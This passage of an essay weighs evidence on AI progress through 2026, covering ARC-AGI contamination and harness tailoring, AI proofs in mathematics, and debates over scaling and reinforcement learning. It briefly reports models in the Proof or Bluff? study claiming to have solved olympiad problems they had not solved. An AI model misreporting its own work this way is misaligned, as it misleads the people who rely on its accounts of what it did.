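A secret puzzle may still be familiar to a model that has practiced on many similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company could have a model invent puzzles in the same style and solve them, check the solutions by computer, train the model on the successful reasoning, and repeat. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with the first two versions of the benchmark, intentionally or not. In one test, Gemini 3 wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, which are the correct color codes for ARC puzzles, although the prompt gave only the numbers and never mentioned ARC. In a press report that firestar464 and Yuli Ban (2026) discuss in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, Chollet put OpenAI's spending on such training at "tens of millions" and called it "preemptive brute forcing".

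The color codes prove that Gemini had seen ARC material, but not how much this helped. Results from tiny networks suggest that practice alone can raise scores substantially. One 2025 ARC Prize winner, a network with about 7 million parameters, is far too small to hold a conversation, yet it scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Another winning network trained only on the puzzle it was solving, and it still solved 20% to 34% of ARC-AGI-1. So a fair number of the original puzzles require neither practice nor a store of knowledge, and a high score on them is weak evidence of general intelligence.

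Success after practice is still meaningful, because the private puzzles have their own rules. A model that gets better at them by practicing on other puzzles must have learned something that carries over, much as Lake and Baroni's network learned to combine words by training on ever-changing grammars. But the practice objection does undermine the claim that the model could do equally well on a kind of task that nobody had prepared it for.

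ARC Prize took more precautions with the games. It made only 25 public and built the 110 private ones to work differently. To check that two games were distinct, the designers looked for a single program that could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. A lab could still invent thousands of games in the same format for training, and outsiders can't easily find out whether it has.

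Developers can also tailor the software around a model to the puzzles. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had existing models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. ARC Prize doesn't count scores on the public games as progress, because anyone who has seen the games can build that knowledge into their system. The reported 99% was also somewhat inflated, since the team reran low-scoring games with another model and counted the better result.

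Frieder's entry is harder to dismiss, because it scored 75.56% on games it had not seen. While it played, its agents recorded confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files, and the model's parameters never changed in response to the games. A language model can therefore learn an unfamiliar game by experiment, without training on it. But people did a great deal of engineering to prepare the system for this one contest, and Frieder credits the result to many separate design choices.

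### A moving target

By the time models mastered each version, Chollet and his colleagues were working on the next. Opponents of the skeptics may see this as moving the target whenever someone hits it. Intenex argued in September 2026 that a near-perfect score on the best-known test of progress toward AGI, which had been made harder several times, should count as AGI or close to it.

Chollet answers that passing the tests was never meant to show that AGI had arrived. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the aim of the series as measuring the remaining gap between AI and people, which is "definitionally a moving target". He had made a similar point earlier, when he announced o3's result. He wrote then that passing the test would not amount to AGI, that ARC-AGI-2 had been in preparation since 2022, and that work on a third version had begun. On his account, AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks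 that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

This shows that he didn't change the rules after the fact. It also means that a low score on a new version, like a new list of failures from Marcus, carries little information, because the designers look for tasks that current models can't do. The standard is also demanding, since a system could do nearly all human work and still fail it over one odd kind of puzzle.

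How long each gap lasted is the more useful figure for timelines. The gap on ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from single digits to 75% on its public puzzles in nine months, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 99.9% in less than six months. Progress sped up partly because few large labs cared about the puzzles in 2020 and several now compete on them. Even so, anyone who took the near-zero scores of March 2026 as a sign that AGI was far off was relying on a gap that closed by September.

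Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans a fourth version of ARC-AGI for early 2027, which will test whether models can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. Models may well score close to zero at first. Given what happened with the earlier versions, it seems better to see how long the low scores last before drawing any conclusion about AI timelines.

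## Mathematics as a test of novelty

When a model does well on Chollet's games, a skeptic can suspect that its developers trained it on thousands of similar ones. Unsolved problems in mathematics leave less room for this suspicion because they have no known answer to train on. Mathematical olympiads, which are competitions for school students, also provide new problems every year, though of a more modest kind.

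Proofs are also easier to check than most kinds of work. Mathematicians use Lean for the strictest check. It is a language in which a proof spells out every step so a computer can verify it. As Cutts (2026) explains in *AI is turning math into a science*, a fairly simple program called a kernel checks the proof. People still have to confirm that the statement being proved means what mathematicians intended, and they usually try more than one kernel in case the proof exploits a bug.

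If language models only rearrange what they have read, they should fail at open problems. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave the best-known version of this view in 2021, calling a language model a "stochastic parrot" that works by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". In October 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models of the time could not truly reason. LeCun said on the Big Technology Podcast in March 2025 that language models have a "gigantic memory and retrieval ability" but can't invent solutions to new problems. Marcus was more careful, predicting in 2024 that methods that rely on verifiable answers would help mathematics more than other fields.

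Some mathematicians also expected little of AI. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that Hugo Duminil-Copin, a 2022 Fields medalist, said in an interview published in December 2025 that AI was useful mainly for writing and transcription.

### Olympiad problems

In March 2025, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave reasoning models the six problems of that year's US Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release, before any model could have trained on them. Human experts marked the full proofs for the resulting paper, *Proof or Bluff?*, whereas most earlier tests had covered only final answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the points, and no other model reached 5%. Nearly all the models' answers included a claim to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they haven't.

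That July, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, each solving five of the six problems and scoring 35 out of 42 points. Their reasoning models wrote proofs in English within the contest's two sessions of four and a half hours. OpenAI said its model had no tools or internet access, and it had three former medalists mark the work. Google's model, Gemini Deep Think, explored several lines of reasoning in parallel and was given general hints on approaching such problems. The contest's coordinators marked Google's answers. The startup Harmonic also solved five problems, with a system that wrote its proofs in Lean. A year earlier, Google's best system had fallen one point short of gold, even though people had translated the problems into Lean for it and it took up to three days on some of them.

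None of these systems solved the sixth problem of 2025. The task was to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a grid of 2,025 by 2,025 squares while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and each column. Leaving the diagonal uncovered, the obvious choice, takes 4,048 tiles. A cleverer pattern needs only 2,112, and the solver must also prove that no pattern needs fewer. A skeptic could fairly say that the models had missed the one problem that called for an unusual construction.

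In July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their systems had scored 100% on that year's contest, AFP reported. According to NDTV, seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores. Sixteen months had passed since *Proof or Bluff?*

Success at olympiads counts against the claim that models can only repeat proofs they have seen. But each problem has a solution that its author already knows and that a well-prepared teenager can find in about an hour and a half with familiar techniques. A skeptic could accept the perfect scores and still doubt that a model would ever prove something that experts had tried and failed to prove.

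### The unit distance conjecture

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier about how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of one unit, each point away from the edge has four others at that distance. Shrinking the grid until five steps make one unit raises that number to 12, because you can go five steps along a row or column, or three steps one way and four the other (3² + 4² = 5²). Larger grids allow distances that occur even more often.

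Erdős conjectured that the number of such partners per point grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*, even one as small as *n*^0.01. The model found an infinite family of arrangements in which it grows at least as fast as some fixed power of *n*. A system that only produced the most likely text on the subject would presumably have said that the conjecture was true.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model was a general-purpose one, not trained specially for mathematics or aimed at this problem, and that outside mathematicians checked the proof. OpenAI had reason to be careful. In 2025 one of its executives had announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, when it had really found existing solutions in the literature.

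### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The question was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

The outside force makes the problem sound easier than it is. Anyone can write down a flow that reaches infinite speed and then calculate the force needed to produce it, but that force usually becomes infinite as well. A much simpler equation has the same difficulty:

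*u*′ = *u*² + *f*

Here *u* is a speed, *u*′ is its rate of change and *f* is the outside force. Suppose we want the speed to be 1/(1 − *t*)², which becomes infinite at time 1. The force needed is

*f* = *u*′ − *u*² = 2/(1 − *t*)³ − 1/(1 − *t*)⁴

and this becomes infinite too. But if the speed is 1/(1 − *t*), then *u*′ and *u*² both equal 1/(1 − *t*)². They cancel exactly, so the speed still becomes infinite but needs no force at all.

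OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a similar cancellation in a vortex that spirals inward, getting narrower and longer. Several terms in the equations grow without limit, but they cancel so precisely that the outside force stays smooth.

The general strategy came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who build a flow from an infinite series of layers (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). Terence Tao (2026), a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes how the layers interact in a related proof. Each new layer is a small, fine ripple, which the larger motion amplifies exponentially until the ripple takes over, just in time for the next one. If each ripple takes over in half the time of the last, for example, infinitely many takeovers fit into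 a finite time. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could make this work only with a force that was not smooth. OpenAI and a rival team both seem to have overcome this obstacle.

OpenAI's staff organized the search but left the mathematics to the agents. They assigned groups of agents to every open Millennium problem and to some easier problems, and gave different groups different versions of each question. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They had software collect the most useful findings from each group and pass them on. A group of about 10,000 agents produced the proof 88 hours after the start.

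OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the search cost several million dollars. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on this problem, which a person would need about 1,600 years to read at the speed LeCun assumed when he compared models with children. By Chollet's definition, which rewards learning from little experience, this is not very intelligent behavior. But nobody has shown that people could have found the proof by reading and writing at random for long enough, so volume alone doesn't explain the success.

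OpenAI had started after hearing a rumor about the rival team, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) reports that the pair had worked for almost a year with Claude and OpenAI's Codex before a breakthrough on August 15. They had put all their drafts into Codex, and Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on them. OpenAI answered that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work, but it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

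The drafts raise a question of contamination as well as credit. Even in the worst case, they can't have supplied the whole proof, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had only an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes. In November they published their own proof for a fluid with no outside force, again with heavy use of AI.

### The October releases

On October 6, OpenAI published 372 more results on open problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average cost at roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a subscription product. These results are therefore a better guide than Navier–Stokes to what a model can do without much help or money.

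OpenAI's results vary in quality. In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) complains that OpenAI spread them over 719 files, often failed to credit earlier ideas and left in errors serious enough to justify a retraction. OpenAI supplied Lean versions of many of the proofs, which protects those results, but not the others, against mistakes in the written text.

On October 26, OpenAI announced three larger results in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. One was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions. That conjecture is about how little room is needed to turn a needle in every direction, and human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025. The model found the proof on October 18, and a Lean version followed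 a day later. OpenAI called the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organize groups to understand them, so most of the human work began after the proof was finished.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann formulated the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, in 1859. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the hypothesis is that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. This would limit how far the number of primes can differ from its expected value. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard estimate is 78,628, an error of 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, which is 1,000 when the limit is a million.

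On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean and has no readable paper, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists the checks that the maintainers of Lean and its library, Mathlib, reported the next day. Two tools confirmed that the theorem matches the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, and several independently written programs accepted the proof.

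Experts understand only the outline so far. The proof descends from an argument that Sergei Stepanov devised for a simpler setting, where the problem is to limit how many solutions an equation has in a finite number system. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero at every solution many times over, in the sense that (*x* − 3)⁵ is zero five times over at 3. Counted this way, a polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree. If the degree is 1,000 and each solution counts 50 times, there are at most

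1,000 ÷ 50 = 20

solutions. With ordinary whole numbers this trick breaks down, because counting a zero many times over involves derivatives, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge explains that a long chain of theta lifts can replace the repeated zeros. A theta lift is an operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed a chain of √*X* lifts to deal with the primes up to *X*.

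According to the statement, Alpöge was already combining two ideas in a toy version of the problem, and he guided Claude to a setting where the same combination might work. He credits Claude with tens of astonishing steps after that, and writes that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline of the main advances covers about six weeks, from an OpenAI result related to Stepanov's method on October 6 to November 16, although he and Claude had been working together for months. Mowshowitz notes that forecasters had recently put the date of a proof around 2035.

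### Marcus on human guidance

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that AI had achieved it alone or that AGI had arrived. He wrote that a brilliant mathematician had steered the work for months and that, as far as he could tell, current AI could not have done it without one.

Two earlier attempts support him. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had found a new result about the zeros of the zeta function. In September, OpenAI's agents tried every open Millennium problem and solved only Navier–Stokes, though staff soon took agents off the others. An expert's sense of direction probably did make the difference with Riemann, at least in 2026.

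His point applies much less to the other results, because OpenAI's staff organized its agents rather than giving them mathematical ideas, and most of the October 6 results needed only one prompt. A controlled test, the second round of First Proof, provides similar evidence. Mathematicians contributed ten research-level problems that they had solved but never posted online. Tao (2026) reports in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that experts gave a passing grade to at least one of four AI systems on seven of the ten, and that each problem cost tens to hundreds of dollars. Unlike OpenAI's announcements, this test counts failures too, though any single system would have passed at most seven problems and probably fewer.

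Marcus also argued that the success depended on tools that few other fields have, namely Lean and a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics. Medicine and business have nothing like them. That is a good reason not to assume that these abilities will carry over, and it fits his 2024 prediction. But the models did not always rely on Lean to find their proofs. OpenAI's agents had finished with Navier–Stokes before another model spent 17 hours putting the argument into Lean, and mathematicians checked the Erdős disproof themselves. (Whether a model that uses a proof checker is neurosymbolic is a separate dispute.)

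Marcus compared the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, a feat of brute force that led to little else. Buckmaster had used the same comparison for Navier–Stokes, but to convey how large a turning point it was. The comparison is weak on generality, the point that matters to Marcus. Claude, unlike Deep Blue, also writes software and explains tax law, and the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture was general-purpose.

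Marcus added that no new techniques or concepts had yet come out of the proof, which was fair two days after its release. *After the heroes* (McBurnett 2026) reports that within ten days of the announcement, a company called Axiom had extended the method to further families of number systems, on the assumption that three published theorems hold. The method counts as a technique if it can be applied elsewhere, even if nobody yet understands it well.

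### Proofs that nobody understands

Other critics accept that the theorems are true but deny that AI has solved the problems. In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish two senses of "proof". A logical proof is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check. An intelligible proof conveys ideas that mathematicians can grasp, share and build on. Historically the two went together, because nobody could construct a very long logical proof without understanding why the theorem was true. AI can now produce a logical proof that is not intelligible, and they hold that an answer becomes a solution only when it has both kinds of proof. They compare OpenAI's "yes" on Navier–Stokes to 42, the computer's useless answer to life, the universe and everything in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

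The Riemann proof fits their description even better. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Cutts calculates that reading the code at ordinary speed would take someone more than 13 working years. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede suggest that the flood of such proofs may lead mathematicians to rethink what they want a proof to be.

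Torres cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper doesn't match the written one. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but readers can't rely on it to confirm that the written argument is correct.

These are serious complaints about what mathematicians receive, but they are weaker evidence about what the models can do. If a hermit left behind a correct proof that nobody could follow, we would regret the lack of an explanation but wouldn't doubt that the hermit could solve new problems. Premise 2 is about that ability, since it claims that the design of language models keeps them from handling unfamiliar problems. The complaints matter for premise 3, because explaining a result is part of a mathematician's job, and a model that could only produce unreadable proofs would lack part of general intelligence.

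Models have also begun to help explain proofs, as McBurnett's account of the following ten days shows. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the Riemann proof in about 300,000 lines, roughly 1/58 of its original length, and added a reading guide. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo directed three AI systems in writing a 265-page exposition, and Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State used Claude to produce a 73-page account that marks the steps still taken on trust. In each case a person decided what needed explaining, and experts will need more time to judge how well these texts explain it.

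In his essay, based on a July 2026 lecture, Tao assumes for the sake of argument that AI will become good at research mathematics and asks what mathematicians should then want. He divides the life of a result into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting it accepted and working it into the field's standard theory. AI has sped up the first two the most. He calls its record on explanation "decidedly mixed", because models explain trivial steps at length and new ones too briefly. He also thinks AI prose can be too polished, because it lacks the apologies and careful detours by which a human author shows the reader where the difficulty lies.

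Tao also worries that an early AI proof could spoil a good problem. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) pointed out that Navier–Stokes matters little for practical work such as weather forecasting, and that much of its value lay in the further advances that trying to solve it might produce. An AI solution could end that effort without producing those advances. He therefore proposes that people publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. The Riemann proof would have failed that test in November. But the rule concerns the health of the profession, and it is compatible with the view that models already solve problems that people can't.

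### Which kinds of novelty

People who say that a model has done something new may mean several things, and the results satisfy different ones.

| What was new | Olympiads | Erdős and Navier–Stokes | OpenAI's October 6 results | Riemann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The problem itself | Yes | No | No | No |
| The answer, to everyone | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A step that experts had sought and missed | No | Yes | Varies | Yes, partly Alpöge's |
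| A question that the model chose to ask | No | No | No | No |
| A theory that others can use | No | No | No | Too early to tell |

The second and third rows contradict the strongest form of the skeptics' claim. The answer to Navier–Stokes was not in any training data, and the people who knew the method best had failed to find the missing step, so the agents can't have found the answer by recalling or lightly adapting a published proof. The agents started from a human strategy, as most mathematicians do.

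AI-assisted work doesn't always produce a new idea, though. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026) describes a case where it didn't. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2. One solution is *x* = 3, *y* = 5, and a standard rule turns it into another, *x* = 1.29, *y* = 0.383, and then into infinitely many more. The rank of a curve is the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others in this way, apart from a finite number. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32.

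That was fast, since the previous step, from 28 to 29, had taken 18 years. But the searches used a technique that Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006, so models helped people get more out of an old idea. Neither people nor models have settled the deeper question of whether ranks have an upper limit. The case shows a limit of the systems of late 2026, not a general inability, since models had already gone beyond old ideas elsewhere.

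Skeptics can argue most easily from the last two rows of the table. People chose every one of these problems, and some had guided research for decades before a model worked on them. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) observes that even Tao's five stages begin only once someone has a claim to prove. Claude's August result on the zeta function is a partial exception, because nobody had asked for it. Claude also offered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it. But the result arose from a request to work on a famous problem, and it falls far short of posing a question that occupies other people for years. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports a prediction by Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, that within a few years models will propose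 new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs.

The same essay uses a nineteenth-century example to show why theories matter. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois explained the same fact with a new framework that transformed algebra, and mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's proof. So far, the AI proofs of 2026 look more like Abel's work than Galois's. Alpöge seems to agree, since he takes the difficulty of his own proof as a sign that number theorists still lack the right concepts.

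A skeptic who now says that models can solve problems but not build theories may be right about the models of late 2026. But very few mathematicians have built anything like Galois's theory, and most spend their careers proving theorems within frameworks that others created. If general intelligence means matching people in general rather than the greatest people, an inability to build theories is much weaker evidence for a long timeline than an inability to solve new problems would have been.

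## Whether reasoning models count as scaling

The models that proved those theorems and solved Chollet's puzzles were reasoning models, not just larger versions of GPT-3. Skeptics had said that scaling would not be enough, so they can claim the successes as support. Their opponents can do the same, since companies got there by spending ever more computation on neural networks. The two sides often mean different things by "scaling", which can refer to:

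- more pretraining alone, with larger networks and more text
- more computation anywhere, including trial-and-error training and longer working at answer time
- building any system around a learned network, without writing in rules about the subject by hand

Marcus (2025) has the narrowest of these in mind. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he says he had argued against scaling "as it was then defined (pretraining data and compute)". That fairly describes how OpenAI got from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but by early 2025 OpenAI was describing pretraining and reasoning as two complementary things to scale.

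### The largest pretraining runs

GPT-4.5 is the best single test of the narrow meaning of scaling. OpenAI released it in February 2025, two months after announcing o3. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) described it as the company's largest model, improved by more pretraining and "without reasoning". It knew more and conversed more naturally, but it scored 10% on ARC-AGI-1, far below the o3 preview. It also scored 0% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder, though o3 scored only 1% or 2%.

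Marcus gave another example in his New York Times article *How to Rethink A.I.*, writing that Grok 4 had 100 times as much training as Grok 2 but was only moderately better. This is a less clean test because xAI, Grok's developer, put much of the extra computation into trial-and-error training.

GPT-5 used less training computation than GPT-4.5. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly 100 times as much as the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and another such step would have taken 10^27 operations. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI got more improvement per dollar from the training that follows pretraining. This spending decision doesn't show that pretraining had stopped working. GPT-4.5 also probably used only about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, so we should expect a smaller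 improvement than between earlier generations.

Figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 suggest that pretraining had not hit a wall. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5 and give each one's prediction error, the average of −log *p*, on code from OpenAI's own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that this error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose by about

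*e*^0.022 − 1 ≈ 2% a year, and then by *e*^0.156 − 1 ≈ 17% a year

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) concludes that gains from pretraining have not leveled off. The sudden improvement may partly be catch-up. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the improvement came partly from better methods as well as from more computation.

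*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that prediction error leaves out everything a model learns from later trial-and-error training. The skeptics were therefore right that the pretraining of 2024 and 2025 did not by itself produce o3's abilities, but those who said pretraining had stopped improving models were wrong.

### What Chollet and LeCun think changed

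Chollet, writing on the ARC Prize site, took o3 as proof that "architecture is everything". He assumed that o3 ran a guided search. But a month later, DeepSeek published its method for training R1, an ordinary transformer that achieved results similar to o1's without a separate search program. DeepSeek had changed the training much more than the architecture. Chollet also granted that performance on new tasks improves with more computation, at least up to the level he tested. So even if o3 contained a new idea, that idea could be scaled too.

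LeCun describes systems that generate many answers and select the best as "no longer pure LLMs". He also told Manyika that the basic idea of such a search has been known since the 1960s. It is reasonable to say those systems aren't pure LLMs, but the description doesn't fit a model like R1, which can write a single chain of reasoning and then answer.

Both descriptions leave out how much these systems depend on pretraining. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* explains that every reasoning model starts as a pretrained base model. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* cites evidence from openly available models that trial-and-error training works much better after more pretraining. It also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that developers had scaled models up because small ones "weren't smart enough" for further training on human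 ratings. Someone who uses "scaling" to mean more computation at any stage can therefore count o3 as a success for scaling, and can add that scaling up pretraining made it possible.

### Marcus and the neurosymbolic dispute

Marcus goes further than Chollet and argues that the new systems support his own position. In 2023 OpenAI let its models write and run Python programs. Marcus counts a language model with a Python interpreter as neurosymbolic, and he quotes Chollet as agreeing. He also counts systems that work with proof checkers, and says that reasoning models borrow from symbolic AI when they try several solutions and combine the results.

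Marcus has some right to feel vindicated. He has called for hybrids of neural networks and symbolic systems since 2001, while Geoffrey Hinton mocked them. Hinton said in 2018 that recent progress had come from taking in data, "not from people putting programs inside". Marcus replies that adding a code interpreter to a model is putting a program inside.

But the network itself writes the program for each problem, and the interpreter runs it. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, is known for "the bitter lesson", the observation that general methods using more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. He told Nature that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". An interpreter that runs any program contains hardly any handcrafted knowledge of chemistry or geometry, so using one is compatible with Sutton's advice.

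In 1986 the neural network researchers David Rumelhart, Paul Smolensky, James McClelland and Hinton had also described how a network could use external symbols. Their example was a person multiplying two three-digit numbers. Nobody can see the answer at a glance, but a person can write the numbers down, recognize that 7 × 9 is 63, write down the digits and move to the next pair. On this account the symbols can stay on the paper, and the brain needs only a network that has learned to read and write them. A reasoning model's written working serves much the same purpose. Marcus can answer that the symbols are still essential, but his opponents had already allowed for that.

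Marcus's strongest evidence comes from Grok 4, whose results on a 2,500-question exam he called "one of the most vindicating things I have ever seen". Scientific American reports that the model scored 25.4% without tools and 38.6% with them. But the tools included web search as well as code, and improving a score by looking up facts is not evidence that a network needs symbolic rules to reason. It is unclear how much of the gain came from code.

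Some important successes involved no tools. In 2024, Google's AlphaProof narrowly missed Olympiad gold with proofs in Lean. Marcus (2024) then predicted, in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, that the approach behind ChatGPT "will soon flame out". A year later, an OpenAI model reached the gold standard, and OpenAI says it used no tools. Marcus could still call the sampling and selection around such a model symbolic, but by that definition hardly any modern system is a pure neural network.

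*The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) calls neurosymbolic AI a "broad church". Chollet includes AlphaGo, which beat a champion at Go in 2016. If the term is that broad, neurosymbolic AI may well be the way to general intelligence, but companies have already been building it for a decade. LeCun has called neurosymbolic methods "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn, so the skeptics don't agree that symbols were what was missing.

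Marcus doesn't think that adding an interpreter is enough. He wrote in 2025 that models still rely heavily on similar examples from their training when they write code, so the code often fails on unfamiliar problems. If so, the interpreter can't explain a success on an unfamiliar problem, because the network had to write the right program first. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes a hybrid that used nearly a hundred times less energy than a language model, but he grants that its makers built it for one purpose. He calls the neurosymbolic approach "just a starting point".

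### What trial-and-error training adds

If this training teaches a model new ways to reason, then computation spent on it can buy abilities that pretraining didn't supply. If it only draws out what a model could already do, its benefits may run out. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. (Reinforcement learning is the technical name for training by trial and error.) If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

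1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 2%, a model will probably fail on a single attempt but has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. The table shows what happens if training makes one such problem easy and another impossible.

| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Average score, 1 attempt | Average score, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
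| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and his coauthors found this pattern in real models, though less extreme. On problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine points at 128 attempts. The researchers also read the base model's working on 25 of the hardest school arithmetic problems it had solved. For 24 of them, at least one attempt was correct throughout, so lucky guesses were not the main reason for the base models' success.

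*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a much smaller model. After training, the model solved 29 problems that the base model had got wrong when it always chose the most probable token. With random sampling, the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

The training method explains much of this. In a common version, the model makes a group of attempts at a problem, and each attempt gets a signal of

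(its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts are right and score 1, and the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct attempts get a signal of +1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what worked. If all eight fail, every signal is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that these are the problems a model would need to learn from to get beyond its present limits.

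There are ways around this. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots, so no model could have seen it. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the test problems in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Sun and colleagues first rewarded the model for programs that passed some of their tests, then only for programs that passed all of them. For about 450 further rounds of training, it almost never succeeded. Then its success rate rose sharply, and it eventually solved the whole family. But on other tasks, similarly trained models did poorly when the solution required a kind of idea they had not practiced.

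Cai and colleagues had a teacher supply worked solutions to a few problems at the edge of a model's ability before each round of trial-and-error training. The share of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary trial-and-error training lowered it by 0.5 points. This helps a small model catch up, but the best model has no stronger model to use as a teacher.

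Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They pretrained a small model only on invented arithmetic problems with two to ten steps. More practice on problems of that length made the model more reliable but didn't help it solve longer ones. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 steps, which it could already solve occasionally, helped it solve even those with 15 to 20 steps. Practice still depended on pretraining, since the model could learn to reason about a new setting if 1% of its pretraining data had come from that setting, but not if only 0.1% had.

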